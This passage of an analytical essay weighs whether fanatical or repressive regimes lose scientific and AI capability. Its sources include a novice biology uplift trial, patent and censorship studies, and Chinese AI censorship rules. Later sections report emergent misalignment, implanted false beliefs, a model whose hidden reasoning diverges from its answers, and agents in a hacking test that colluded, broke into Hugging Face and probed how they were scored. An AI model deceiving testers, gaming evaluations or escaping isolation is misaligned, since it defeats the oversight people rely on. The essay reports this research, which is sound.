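Aum had plenty of money for biology but little hands-on skill. An AI model that could coach an untrained person might supply some of that skill, and it would spare a secretive group the risk of recruiting outsiders. By 2025 the leading models outperformed experts on written tests of biological knowledge and laboratory troubleshooting. It was less clear whether they would help a beginner do laboratory work, because most published studies had asked people to plan experiments or find information, and the few laboratory studies were very small or short.

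*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports the first large laboratory trial. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned them to two groups. One group could use the internet, and the other could also use the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Over eight weeks in summer 2025, participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. They used harmless materials, and the staff who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from.

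The main measure was how many people completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. Experts and skilled forecasters had predicted 27% with AI and 12% without.

So few people succeeded that, even if AI had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it. Hong and colleagues then pooled the evidence from all the tasks in an analysis they had not planned in advance. It suggests that AI makes success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. AI could therefore have slightly reduced the success rate, had no effect or raised it to two and a half times as high.

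Other results also suggested a modest benefit from AI. Among participants with AI, 69% succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55% of those without it, and they succeeded about six days sooner on average. Hong and colleagues divided the work into 22 steps, and for 21 of them, a larger share of the AI group completed the step. But on the more technical questions, the models often made mistakes that beginners were poorly equipped to catch. People who used AI more did no better than those who used it less, and participants with and without AI both rated YouTube the most helpful resource.

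The trial was easier than Aum's situation in some ways. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to hide, obtain materials or combine the separate tasks into one project. It was harder in that they had only 39 four-hour sessions, about a month of full-time work, whereas Aum spent years. Fanatics may also persist long after a paid student would have given up. Endo had partial training, and someone like him could recognize more of a model's errors and ask better questions than a beginner, so the average effect on beginners may understate what AI could do for a group like Aum.

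The result is also dated. Most participants' work relied on models released before July 2025, and those available by late 2026 are far more capable. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their figures as a worst case. Their trial is good evidence that models that scored high on written tests did not turn beginners into competent laboratory workers in mid-2025, but it is weak evidence about what current models would do. The companies' automatic filters for dangerous requests were also switched off, so the trial did not measure how much help those filters would have blocked.

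## What comparisons across countries show

Case histories show how dogma ruined one field or a patron protected another, but not how much repression harms research on average. Economists have tried to estimate that harm by comparing many countries over many years. Their main difficulty is that nobody has measured how fanatical governments are. The available ratings cover democracy or academic freedom, which means the freedom to choose research questions, publish, teach and exchange ideas without political interference.

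The usual source on academic freedom is an index from the V-Dem Institute, a research group at the University of Gothenburg. More than 2,000 experts answer five questions about the countries they know, including how freely scholars choose their research and whether the authorities spy on campuses. A statistical model turns their answers into a score from 0 to 1. In 2021 China, Iran and Saudi Arabia all scored below 0.25. Of these three, Althaus and colleagues count only Iran as clearly fanatical. The index measures how tightly a government controls its scholars, so a government can score low whether it acts out of conviction or just to stay in power.

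Research output is easier to count, but the counts are incomplete. Economists mostly use patents and the number of later patents that cite them. Governments do not publish patents on secret weapons, the projects on which repressive regimes have done best, so these counts would barely reflect work like the Soviet atomic bomb.

### Academic freedom and patents

Audretsch, Fisch and colleagues (2024), in *Academic freedom and innovation*, combined the V-Dem index of academic freedom with patent records for 157 countries from 1900 to 2015. They found that when a country's academic freedom rose by one standard deviation, it filed 41% more patent applications two years later. Patent citations rose by 29% after five years, after controlling for the number of patents. One standard deviation is a large change, about 0.3 on the index. Between 2011 and 2021, scores fell by 0.56 in Brazil, 0.25 in Russia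 and 0.15 in the United States.

The estimates use fixed effects, which compare each country with itself at other times. If Sweden has always been freer than Egypt and has always filed more patents, the estimates exclude that permanent difference, because many things besides freedom could explain it. They also exclude worldwide trends, such as the growth of patenting since 1900. They cannot exclude the effects of other things that changed in a country at the same time as academic freedom. South Korea became richer, more democratic and better educated as its universities became freer, and any of these changes could have led to more patents.

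The 41% figure is also an average across countries that differ widely. Among the 25 countries with the most patents, one standard deviation more freedom goes with 115% more applications. Among the 82 countries outside the top 75, it goes with about 6% fewer. Perhaps freedom helps only where there are laboratories and trained people to make use of it. But this comparison groups countries by how much they patent, which is the outcome to be explained, and that can exaggerate the contrast.

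### Whether democracy affects patents in other ways

To get closer to cause and effect, Audretsch and colleagues used instrumental variables. An instrument is something that affects the outcome only by changing the suspected cause. One instrument was how democratic a country had been five years earlier. Democratization tends to free universities. If patents then increase, and democracy affects patents in no other way, the increase must come from academic freedom. By this method, one standard deviation more academic freedom leads to 61% more patent applications.

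Democracy very probably affects patents in other ways. Acemoglu, Naidu and colleagues, in *Democracy Does Cause Growth*, estimate that becoming democratic raises a country's GDP per person by about 20% in the long run, and richer countries have more companies that can afford research. Democracies may also protect inventors' property better. Audretsch and colleagues acknowledge that researchers still disagree about whether democracy affects innovation directly.

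The study's own results add to the doubt. Using democracy as the instrument raises the estimated gain in citations from 29% to more than 200%. Academic freedom is unlikely to have so large an effect, and the figure probably includes many other effects of democracy. The estimate for patents is not very stable, dropping from 61% to 25% after controlling for income, population and migration. Some of that drop may come from the smaller sample, since population data are missing for many earlier years and income shows almost no effect in the calculation.

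They also used a country's academic freedom five years earlier as the instrument, which gave an estimate of 39%. This helps rule out the possibility that success in inventing leads governments to free their universities. Prosperity or good government could still be a common cause of both, because a country that was prosperous and well run five years earlier usually still is.

*Academic Freedom and Innovation* (2023), an earlier version of the study, calculated that the recent worldwide decline in academic freedom had already reduced the number of patents by 4.0% to 6.7%. This calculation assumes that the whole association between academic freedom and patents is causal, so the result is better treated as a rough upper estimate than as a measured loss.

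### The disputed effect of democracy

*Does democracy cause innovation?* (Gao, Zang and colleagues, 2017) used data on 156 countries from 1964 to 2010 to compare those that became democratic with those that did not. It found that democracy had no direct positive effect on the number of patents, their citations or their originality.

Audretsch and colleagues cite this finding to defend their instrument, since it suggests that democracy influences patents only through academic freedom. But the finding is also a problem for them, because if democratization freed universities, and freer universities led to many more patents, Gao and colleagues should have seen patents increase after countries became democratic. Gao and colleagues could not have used V-Dem's academic freedom index to separate academic freedom from democracy, since V-Dem added it only in 2020.

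Later studies disagree. Wang, Feng and colleagues, in *The impacts of democracy on innovation*, retested the question on 132 countries between 1980 and 2017 and found that democracy had a positive effect. Seo and Lee (2024), in *Does Democracy Spur Technological Innovation?*, object that this count of patents included applications by foreigners, who often file in a country only because they want to sell there. They used American patents instead, because the same rules apply to inventors from every country.

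In Seo and Lee's data for 101 countries, democracies received about 47% more American patents than non-democracies with similar income, population, trade and research spending. With fixed effects, which control for lasting differences between countries, the advantage shrank to about 6%. Most of the 47% therefore reflects those lasting differences, of which democracy is only one. The 6% may understate democracy's full effect, because it leaves out any gain that comes through higher income or research spending.

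*Democracy's limited impact on innovation* (Ahmed, Khan and colleagues, 2024) found no significant link between democracy and innovation in 61 developing countries. However, its data cover only 2013 to 2020, and few political systems change much in eight years. Sorting countries into democracies and autocracies may also be too crude. *The Political U* (Campos, Coricelli and Frigerio, 2026) separated out hybrid regimes, which mix features of both, and found that they have about 20% lower GDP per person.

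The subject of the research seems to matter more than any of this. Tayebi (2021), in *How Does Democratization Affect the Production of Knowledge?*, counted how often other researchers cited papers from each country between 1996 and 2017. Democratization was associated with about 16% more citations per paper in the social sciences, but had no clear effect on citations in engineering, medicine or agriculture, or on patents. When Tayebi used democratization in neighboring countries as an instrument, the social science figure rose to an implausible 190%, so the exact size is doubtful. The pattern is still believable, because economists and political scientists study the government's performance, which engineers usually do not. It also matches Iran, where the clergy have interfered far more with the social sciences than with physics.

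Together, these studies make it likely that academic freedom helps invention in countries that already do a lot of research, but the size of the benefit is very uncertain. They provide little evidence about fanaticism, because only three governments today are clearly fanatical and a few historical cases have little effect on results based on thousands of observations.

### Catholic censorship in Italy

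Records of religious censorship offer a more direct test of dogma, because they show both a doctrine and the people who enforced it. In 1559 Pope Paul IV issued the first Roman Index, a list of books Catholics were forbidden to read. For *Catholic Censorship and the Demise of Knowledge Production in Early Modern Italy* (2023), Blasutto and de la Croix collected the names of scholars at Italian universities and academies from 1400 to 1750. They then checked which scholars the Church had censored and how many publications by each survive in library catalogs.

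The table gives the number of publications by the median scholar who published anything, counting later editions.

| Region | 1400–1469 | 1470–1539 | 1540–1609 | 1610–1679 | 1680–1749 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy | 72 | 93 | 73 | 40 | 27 |
| Spain and Portugal | 32 | 47 | 33 | 15 | 6 |
| France | 20 | 83 | 87 | 61 | 62 |
| Germany and Austria | 8 | 47 | 59 | 120 | 97 |
| Great Britain and Ireland | 15 | 77 | 146 | 210 | 137 |

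Italian scholars began to fall behind around the time the Church formalized its censorship. In the sixteenth century, the scholars it censored were much more productive than those it didn't. That gap later narrowed, which is consistent with talented people moving to safer subjects.

Blasutto and de la Croix built a mathematical model of this process. In each generation, authors learn from the previous generation's books and choose either conformist or nonconformist work. Censorship removes some nonconformist books, so the next generation has fewer good ones to learn from. More of its able people then choose conformist subjects, which leaves even fewer nonconformist books for the generation after.

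They fitted the model to the historical records and then ran it again without censorship. They estimate that the Church suppressed only about 18% of nonconformist books, but that this reduced the share of nonconformist authors from 52% to 29% over two centuries. Without censorship, the average scholar's output would have been 43% higher on a logarithmic scale (which is not the same as 43% more books). Half of the loss came from people switching to other subjects. By comparison, output would have been 12% higher if Italian incomes had not fallen by about a fifth.

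This is the clearest available picture of an epistemic penalty that compounds, but much of it depends on the model. Banning a book directly leads to fewer later editions, so the measure partly counts censorship itself as lost scholarship. Italy also suffered plagues, wars and the shift of trade to the Atlantic, and the comparison with falling incomes captures only part of that damage. France was mostly Catholic too, but its scholars' output fell much less.

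Catholic and Protestant universities also differed in whom they hired. *Nepotism vs. intergenerational transmission of human capital in Academia (1088–1800)* reports that, in its data, 49.8% of scholars at Catholic institutions published nothing, compared with 13.3% at Protestant ones. It links the gap to differences in nepotism and in how much scholars' sons learned from their fathers. Nepotism might therefore have reduced publishing at Catholic universities even if the Church had not banned books.

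### The Spanish Inquisition

The Spanish Inquisition banned books and tried people for heresy and other offenses. In *The Long Run Effects of Religious Persecution*, Drelichman, Vidal-Robert and Voth (2021) assembled records of 67,521 trials the Inquisition held in Spain between 1478 and 1834. Trials started with secret denunciations, and most of the evidence came from relatives and acquaintances of the accused. At the Inquisition's height, more than a quarter of cases concerned things people had said or written.

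For each town, Drelichman and colleagues worked out the share of years in which the Inquisition tried at least one resident, leaving out years whose records are lost. They compared this with income today, which they estimated from light at night. Median income was €19,450 per person in towns with no recorded trials and below €18,000 in the most heavily persecuted towns. They calculate that Spain's output would be 4.1% higher today if the Inquisition had never existed.

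Education and trust are also lower in towns where the Inquisition was more active. In a town where it was active in half of all years, the share of residents with at least a high school education is about 2.7 percentage points lower than in a similar town where it was never active. The average share is 47.5%.

The Inquisition seems to have targeted richer places, so existing poverty probably doesn't explain the link between persecution and lower income. It funded itself from fines and confiscated property, which gave it good reason to look for heretics in rich towns. Prosperous Castilian towns built hospitals in the early sixteenth century, and persecution was about five times as intense in towns that had one. When Drelichman and colleagues accounted for the hospitals, the link with lower income weakened by about a third but did not disappear.

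The study does not claim to prove cause and effect. Towns that were rich in 1525 could have declined for other reasons over the next five centuries, and about half of all municipalities have no recorded trials, sometimes only because the records are lost. The study also measures income and schooling, not inventions. If its estimate is right, three and a half centuries of persecution caused an economic loss that has lasted almost two hundred years. But losing 4% of national output would not keep a government from paying for advanced weapons.

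### When religious schooling began to matter

Evidence from France suggests that the same doctrine can be harmless in one period and harmful in the next. *Devotion and Development* (2020), by the economist Mara Squicciarini, compares French districts by how devoutly Catholic they were. It measures devotion by the share of priests who refused to swear loyalty to the revolutionary government's church reforms in 1791.

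For most of the nineteenth century, devout districts did about as well economically as the others. They fell behind only after about 1870, when new industries such as chemicals and electrical equipment needed workers with technical training. The state was adding technical subjects to primary schools, and the Church opposed the change. Devout districts adopted the new curriculum more slowly and sent more children to Catholic schools. Ten to fifteen years later, when those children started work, districts with more religious schooling had less industrial employment, especially in skilled industries.

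Squicciarini's result is more convincing than a simple comparison of religious and secular places, because the geography of devotion hardly changed while its economic effect did. The result also makes the epistemic penalty harder to predict, since the harm a doctrine does depends on whether the economy needs the knowledge it opposes. A regime can prosper for decades before that harm appears.

### Why some rulers censor and others adapt

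*Forbidden Fruits* (2022), by Roland Bénabou, Davide Ticchi and Andrea Vindigni, models when governments block science. In the model, discoveries make the economy more productive, but some also weaken religious belief. The government can suppress such a discovery or let it spread. Religious leaders can work to reinterpret their doctrine so that the discovery no longer threatens it.

The model has three long-run outcomes. Where religious belief is weak, the government lets discoveries spread, and belief weakens further. Where belief is very strong, the government has the most to protect, so it suppresses threatening discoveries, belief remains strong, and knowledge stagnates. At intermediate levels of belief, the economists find what they call the "American" outcome, in which religious leaders keep adapting the doctrine and science and faith can both last.

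Fanatics are, by definition, bad at adapting their doctrine, so the theory suggests they would tend to stagnate. But the theory applies only to discoveries that threaten belief. A government in this model has no reason to suppress a better missile engine, which fits Soviet and Iranian progress in weapons.

Bénabou and his co-authors also found that more religious countries, and more religious American states, have fewer patents per person. This is weaker support for the theory than it may appear, because state governments do not censor patents. Something else must explain the American pattern, perhaps what people choose to study or where inventors choose to live.

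### China's research output

China is the hardest case to reconcile with the idea that repression holds science back. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank, ranks countries by their share of the most-cited research papers on important technologies. In its December 2025 update, China led in 66 of 74 technologies. Two decades earlier, the United States had led in nearly all of the technologies the institute tracked. The Nature Index, which counts papers in selected scientific journals, put China well ahead of the United States for 2024, and eight of its top ten institutions were Chinese.

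These rankings probably overstate China's position somewhat, since Chinese scientists cite one another heavily. A country can also lead in papers without leading in products. China's C919 airliner, for example, entered service in 2023 with Western engines. Still, China leads in so many fields that these caveats don't erase its lead.

China may be succeeding in science despite losses from political control of its universities. Audretsch and colleagues estimate how much more a country would invent if it were freer. China scored below 0.25 on academic freedom in 2021, while the United States scored above 0.75. If their average estimate applied to that gap, the United States would file roughly 1.7 times as many patents as an otherwise identical country with China's score. Their estimate for the top 25 countries would make it more than three times as many. But China has about four times as many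 people as the United States, and its research spending has grown more than tenfold since 2000, so it would still be a scientific power even if the larger estimate applied.

An LSE article reports that democracies generally score higher on innovation than autocracies, and that most of the autocracies it highlights do about as well as expected for their economies. China and Vietnam do much better than expected. Both are one-party states whose Communist rulers opened their economies to private business and foreign trade.

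In *Autocracy 2.0* (2025), the American political scientist Jennifer Lind attributes China's success to "smart authoritarianism". She argues that rulers who want growth allow enough openness for innovation, such as private companies, foreign study and international research, while suppressing organized opposition. This resembles a protected enclave that covers much of the economy instead of a few laboratories. The explanation is plausible, but it is easier to apply afterwards than in advance, because calling a government smart once it has succeeded doesn't show how much openness the next one will need.

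In some fields, repression creates demand for new technology. Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman studied Chinese facial recognition companies in *AI-tocracy* (2023). They found that local governments bought more facial recognition technology after political unrest, and that it helped suppress later protests. Companies that won these contracts produced about 49% more software in the next two years, including products for commercial customers. The contracts brought them money, and police cameras could also supply huge numbers of images for training their systems.

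This is good evidence that an authoritarian state can advance a technology because it is authoritarian, but it may not apply to many other technologies. Facial recognition needs the kind of data that a surveillance state collects, and no party doctrine depends on how a computer identifies a face. A police force can also see whether the system finds the right person, so it is a more demanding customer than a Soviet factory manager was.

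Political control can still send scientists in the wrong direction without reducing the number of papers they write. According to Audretsch and colleagues, the Chinese authorities appoint university deans and department heads centrally, and since 2013 every department has been required to have a leader chosen by the party. In *Power and the Direction of Research* (2022), Daron Acemoglu, David Yang and Jie Zhou found that when a new leader took over, researchers shifted their work toward that leader's topics. A few may have found a better subject that way, but if many did it to please a superior, China is exploring fewer ideas than its number of scientists suggests, and a ranking based on papers would not show this.

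### Why China is a poor test of fanaticism

China's rise is strong evidence against the claim that only democracies can reach the technological frontier, but much weaker evidence about fanatical regimes. Althaus and colleagues regard the present leadership as pragmatic, and most of what Chinese engineers need to know does not contradict what the party teaches. The party punishes people who challenge its rule, but it does not ask physicists or chemists to deny their results.

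China under Mao is a better test. His government persecuted scientists as class enemies and suspended the national university entrance examination for about a decade, until 1977. China's scientific rise came after his successors gave up class struggle, as one would expect if fanaticism does more harm than authoritarian rule alone. But in the same years they also opened the country to trade, private business and foreign universities, so the improvement cannot be credited only to the end of fanaticism.

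China's case is also unresolved. Its academic freedom score fell by 0.12 between 2011 and 2021, while its research output grew quickly. Many of the scientists behind that growth trained before the decline, some of them abroad. After the 1933 dismissals in Germany, much of the damage came through the next generation of students and appointments. If tighter control does similar harm in China, most of it would not yet appear in rankings based on papers from the early 2020s.

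## AI models that must hold to a doctrine

Chinese companies build some of the world's best AI models under a legal duty to keep them in line with the Communist Party's positions. Their record is the nearest thing to a test of how much doctrine weakens an AI system. It is a mild test, because the party restricts what chatbots may say about politics and history but does not require them to reject physics or biology. No government is known to have required a leading model to deny a major part of science, as Stalin's government required Soviet biologists to do in 1948.

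### Where doctrine enters a model

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a large collection of text. A government that controls the press influences that text even if it never contacts an AI company. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) searched the Chinese part of a public training dataset for passages that also appear in state-scripted news or in an app that teaches Xi Jinping's ideas. They found matches in 1.64% of the documents, about 41 times the number that came from Chinese-language Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders and institutions, the share ranged from 3% to 24%.

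They then further trained Llama 2, an American open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download and run), on scripted articles. After 6,400 articles, its answers in Chinese were more favorable to China's government than the original's almost 80% of the time. Commercial American models also describe Chinese leaders and institutions more favorably in Chinese than in English, although their makers do not answer to Beijing.

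After this first stage, developers fine-tune the model on a much smaller set of examples that show how it should respond. They can use these examples to teach the model to refuse a question or give the official answer. They can also put doctrine into the written instructions that the model receives before every conversation, or add a filter, a separate program that blocks forbidden questions and answers. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, Pan and Xu describe how the Chinese chatbot Ernie Bot sometimes told users to change the subject and then erased the conversation.

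Owners in open societies can do this too. Elon Musk's company xAI has acknowledged that a software change steered its chatbot Grok toward a particular political topic. *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line* (Uren, 2025) compares Grok with a model from DeepSeek, one of China's leading AI companies.

A regime that also wants good engineering loses the least by using a filter, because a filter leaves the model's knowledge intact and the owner can switch it off for favored users. Doctrine that enters during training is harder to remove and stays in every copy of the model. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) cites research finding that censorship in DeepSeek's R1 model persisted across languages and passed to smaller models trained on R1's answers.

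### China's rules for generative AI

The Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) require AI services to uphold "Core Socialist Values". They forbid content that incites subversion, harms the nation's image or undermines national unity. They also require companies to make their training data more truthful, accurate and diverse.

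The measures do not apply to organizations that develop or use AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. This exemption works much like a protected enclave, since the measures do not stop a weapons laboratory or an AI company's own research team from using a model with no political restrictions.

The Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), a national standard in force since November 2025, turns the general principles into tests. The 31 risks it lists include subversion, but many, such as sex discrimination and breaches of privacy, have nothing to do with doctrine. Developers must keep a list of at least 10,000 forbidden keywords and update it every week. The finished model must refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it should not answer, and no more than 5% of a set it should. Because the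 second set must include questions about China's political system and history, a company cannot comply by making its model refuse everything about China.

The rule on training data may hold developers back more. If more than 5% of the content from a source is "illegal and unhealthy", developers may not use that source. If 6% of the articles on a foreign newspaper's website broke the rules, developers would lose the whole site, including its science coverage. The amount of useful text that companies discard for this reason is unknown. The standard's American translators doubt that the authorities can enforce its stricter parts when competition among Chinese AI companies is so fierce.

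Chinese officials check AI models by questioning them, including about Xi Jinping, according to a Financial Times report cited in The Decoder's *China orders AI companies to align their models with socialist values*. Generative AI services must also register before a public launch, and 611 had done so by November 2025, according to CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the Spillover Effects of Political Alignment*.

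### How close Chinese models are to the frontier

Chinese companies came close to the American leaders under these rules. DeepSeek put its V4 model three to six months behind the best American models, according to CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*. In April 2026, the US government's testing center estimated the gap at about eight months. In July the Chinese company Moonshot introduced Kimi K3, and Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) described it as a sign that the gap might have collapsed. Customers did not seem to mind the censorship. At one point that month, the top five models on OpenRouter, a marketplace for developers, were all Chinese (Fortune, 2026).

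By December the gap looked wider. The testing firm Artificial Analysis scored the leading American model, Claude Fable 5.2, at 65 and the best Chinese one, Kimi K3.1 Pro, at 47, according to the Chinese commentator Qi Ruifeng (2026), in *美国大模型为何再度领先？*. Part of the change came from an October revision of the test, which added more software engineering, scientific work and difficult reasoning. The Kimi model had ranked fourth in the world under the previous version and ranked twelfth under the new one.

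Ordinary users notice less of a difference. On Arena, a website where people compare anonymous answers and vote for the better one, the best Chinese model ranked 22nd in mid-November, according to IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026). But it was only 39 points behind the leader. With that gap, on the usual scale for such ratings, voters would prefer the leader's answer about 56% of the time.

None of these gaps measures how much doctrine weakens a model. Qi points out that Chinese companies have much less computing power than their American rivals, which would hold them back whatever the party required. Rules about politics are also unlikely to make a model worse at software engineering.

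### Refusals and false answers

Pan and Xu put 145 questions about Chinese politics to nine models, up to 100 times each. When they asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused about 60% of the time, DeepSeek 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. The five American models refused less than 3% of the time. Some answers were also false. One Chinese model called Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons. About 22% of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, compared with 6% to 10% for the American models that Pan and Xu scored.

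Pan and Xu tested other explanations for the refusals. If Chinese models were simply worse, or more cautious about everything, they should also have refused far more of the 30 less sensitive questions, but there the gap was much smaller. If Chinese training data were the whole explanation, asking in English should have removed most of the difference, but it did not. ChatGLM, the only one of the four Chinese models released before the 2023 rules took effect, refused least. Pan and Xu still say they have not proved that regulation caused the refusals, since the models differ in many other ways.

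Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, came closer to isolating the doctrine's effect by giving each model the same request and changing only the country. Chinese models were substantially more likely to refuse requests about China than the same requests about a foreign or imaginary place. They were also more likely to refuse help with organizing people than help with expressing an opinion, even for peaceful gatherings in support of the government. General caution cannot explain this pattern. It matches what researchers know about Chinese internet censorship, which suppresses collective action more than criticism. However, the experiment cannot show whether the pattern came from the law, the training data or nervous managers.

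*What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) reports that the Russian models YandexGPT and GigaChat very often refused to answer questions about political figures when asked in Russian, though some apparent refusals may only mean that the model did not recognize the person.

The party sees no harm in a model's refusal to discuss a dissident. Such refusals become part of the epistemic penalty only if they spread to information that the regime or its economy needs. In one small example, DeepSeek refused to give Pan and Xu travel advice about a section of the Great Wall, possibly because a slogan praising Mao is carved into the rocks nearby.

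### Insecure code for Tibet

The best-known evidence of a practical drawback is *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), by the American security company CrowdStrike. Its researchers gave 50 programming tasks to DeepSeek-R1, sometimes adding irrelevant details about who wanted the code. Without these details, 19% of the model's programs had security flaws. The figure rose to 27.2% when the instructions mentioned an industrial control system based in Tibet. CrowdStrike calls this an increase of almost 50%, though it is about 43%. Mentions of the Uyghurs and of Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, also led to less secure code.

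The Tibet result is less solid than it sounds. CrowdStrike ran each combination of details 250 times, so the comparison is between 68 flawed programs and about 48. A gap that large would appear by chance in roughly 3% of comparisons. CrowdStrike tested 120 combinations, so a few such gaps would be likely even if politics had no effect. The company also used another AI model to judge the code, and that model was right 91% of the time when checked against a human. But chance would not explain why subjects the party considers sensitive stand out.

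Even if the effect is real, its cause is uncertain. CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek deliberately taught R1 to write bad code for the party's enemies. It suggests that political training may have given words such as "Uyghurs" negative associations, which affected unrelated work. But R1 could have picked up the same associations from ordinary Chinese news. To tell which explanation is right, researchers would have to train two copies of a model that differed only in their political fine-tuning.

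The closest thing to that experiment removed censorship from a model instead of adding it. In early 2025 the American search company Perplexity retrained R1 to answer questions that the Chinese government censors, and released it as R1 1776. According to Perplexity, the new version did about as well as the original in mathematics and reasoning. This is a better comparison than one between Chinese and American models, because most of the model stayed the same. The result suggests that censorship was not reducing R1's general abilities. It cannot show whether R1 would have been better if its makers had used different training data from the start, since retraining does not restore knowledge that a model never acquired.

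### Whether trained falsehoods spread

Holding a model to a doctrine would do more harm if teaching it one falsehood damaged its judgment elsewhere. Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that narrow training can have wide effects. When they fine-tuned models to write insecure code without telling the user, the models also began to give hostile and harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect called emergent misalignment. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that the effect was strongest in OpenAI's GPT-4o and a Chinese model, Qwen2.5-Coder. The effect did not appear when the code was secure, or when the examples presented the insecure code as educational.

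In the experiments by Betley and colleagues, the same bad code had different effects depending on what the examples implied about the writer's purpose. A model that learns to recite a falsehood as the official position might therefore be damaged less than one that learns to deceive people who trust it. This is a guess, because they did not test political doctrine.

In *Believe It or Not* (2025), Slocum and colleagues implanted false beliefs directly by training models on large numbers of artificial documents that treated a false claim as true. The models often used the claim in related problems and kept to it when challenged, but claims that contradicted basic knowledge of the world were easier to dislodge. A government could probably make a model accept a false account of one battle, but making it deny that genes exist would be harder, because much of what the model has learned about medicine,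 breeding and evolution implies that they do. If the government succeeded, the model would be less useful in those subjects.

Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, studied how good behavior carries over from training to other situations. In *Teaching Claude Why* (2026), Kutasov and colleagues tried several kinds of training on older Claude models. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas cut its own misbehavior in a test made up of fictional dilemmas to about zero. Training on documents that explained the company's principles also helped. Training on cases like those in the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits. In December 2026 Jack Lindsey, an interpretability researcher at Anthropic, wrote that alignment training still "often generalizes poorly".

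These experiments concerned values rather than false claims about the world, but they suggest a difficult choice for a fanatical government. If it trains a model on approved answers, the model will probably pass the censors' tests and keep most of its ability, but its behavior in unfamiliar situations will be hard to predict. If the government trains the model on the reasons behind the doctrine, both the model's loyalty and the doctrine's mistakes may carry over to new situations.

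### Truth-seeking rivals and outward conformity

Althaus and colleagues suggest that fanatics who insist that their AI share their worldview may lose to rivals whose AI is better at finding the truth. They also suggest that the fanatics' AI may instead learn to compartmentalize as they do, professing the doctrine to users while secretly reasoning from evidence.

The Chinese models offer some early support for the second possibility. CrowdStrike found that R1, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, refused to write code for Falun Gong 45% of the time. In the reasoning before these refusals, R1 drew up a detailed plan for the task, and occasionally noted that the group was sensitive but that it should concentrate on the technical problem. Then it replied that it could not help. CrowdStrike had run the model without DeepSeek's app or any outside filter, so the refusal came from the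 model itself. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025), an audit of DeepSeek, also found differences between reasoning and final answers, which were greatest when a question mentioned the Chinese government or used language that might mobilize people.

CrowdStrike could read R1's reasoning in these cases, so nothing was hidden. But the cases show that a model can keep useful knowledge and still give the approved answer, much as Lukyanenko praised Michurin in public while breeding wheat by Vavilov's methods. This weakens the argument that doctrinaire AI must lose to truthful AI, at least where the doctrine concerns only what people may say.

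The argument is stronger where the regime needs to act on the answer. Suppose a ruler asks an AI system why a harvest failed, and the true reason is his own farm policy. A model that gives the approved answer is useless to him, however well it reasoned beforehand. He would need an uncensored version and be willing to read its answer. Stalin, for example, received accurate yields for his branching wheat but still told Lysenko to plant it somewhere else.

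A fanatical regime also doesn't need to train a leading model to get one. Moonshot planned to release Kimi K3 as an open-weight model. A government that downloads such a model can add its own instructions, fine-tuning and filters for a tiny fraction of what the model cost to train. The regime would start from a model that other people had trained on evidence, and would lag the frontier by however long companies took to release their models.

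### Whether the owner can control it

An AI system is under control if it does what its owner intends, even when nobody is checking. Developers cannot yet guarantee this, so they depend on people who look for misbehavior and report it. A regime that punishes people for bad news weakens this safeguard. If the ruler has announced that the national AI is loyal, an engineer who finds it deceiving its testers has good reason to call the result a fluke. A dangerous fault might appear only under rare conditions, as with the RBMK reactor's control rods.

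Political tests can also make a model seem safer than it is. China's 2025 standard lists 31 risks, but not the risk that an AI system might act against its operators' wishes. Refusing 95% of forbidden questions shows that a model can recognize them, but it is almost no evidence of how the model would behave with access to a computer network and a long task to finish.

Chinese officials have heard of the larger danger, loss of control, however. In September 2025 an influential standards body released a framework that kept the party's focus on forbidden content but also covered loss of control, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). In 2026 Xi called for measures "to forestall loss of control", as quoted in MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026). *AI Safety in China #24* describes a report in which a major state-affiliated think tank acknowledges the risk but gives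 it medium-to-low priority because it seems unlikely to arise soon. A ruler who accepts the risk in general may still not learn that a particular system has misbehaved, especially if he chose the people who built it.

Companies in open societies lose control of their systems too. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for their hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, but hundreds of them cooperated. METR, an independent evaluator, concluded that their actions seemed mainly aimed at finding out how the test was scored. OpenAI's employees could report problems without fear of prison, but this did not prevent the break-in.

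Openness made more difference after the incident. METR published its investigation in August, and in November California sued OpenAI, alleging inadequate safeguards. Other companies could learn from the failure within weeks, whereas operators of other Soviet reactors never learned the real cause of the 1975 Leningrad accident. A single incident cannot show which kind of society loses control more often, and a closed state might hide a similar incident completely.

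An insecure dictator has reason to prefer weak advisers to able ones, so he might hesitate to depend on a very capable AI. But he can test an AI in ways he could never test a minister. His engineers can put copies of it through thousands of staged conspiracies and see whether it joins any. The test works only if the model cannot tell a staged plot from a real one and the engineers report the results honestly. The dictator would also have to trust that the engineers had not secretly trained the model to obey them instead.

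## Whether automated research would replace independent scientists

Stalin needed physicists to build a bomb, even though he had the power to imprison them. Harsh regimes have usually had to tolerate some scientists who might leave, object or pass secrets abroad. If AI systems did the research instead, a regime might no longer need these scientists, and driving them out would harm it much less.

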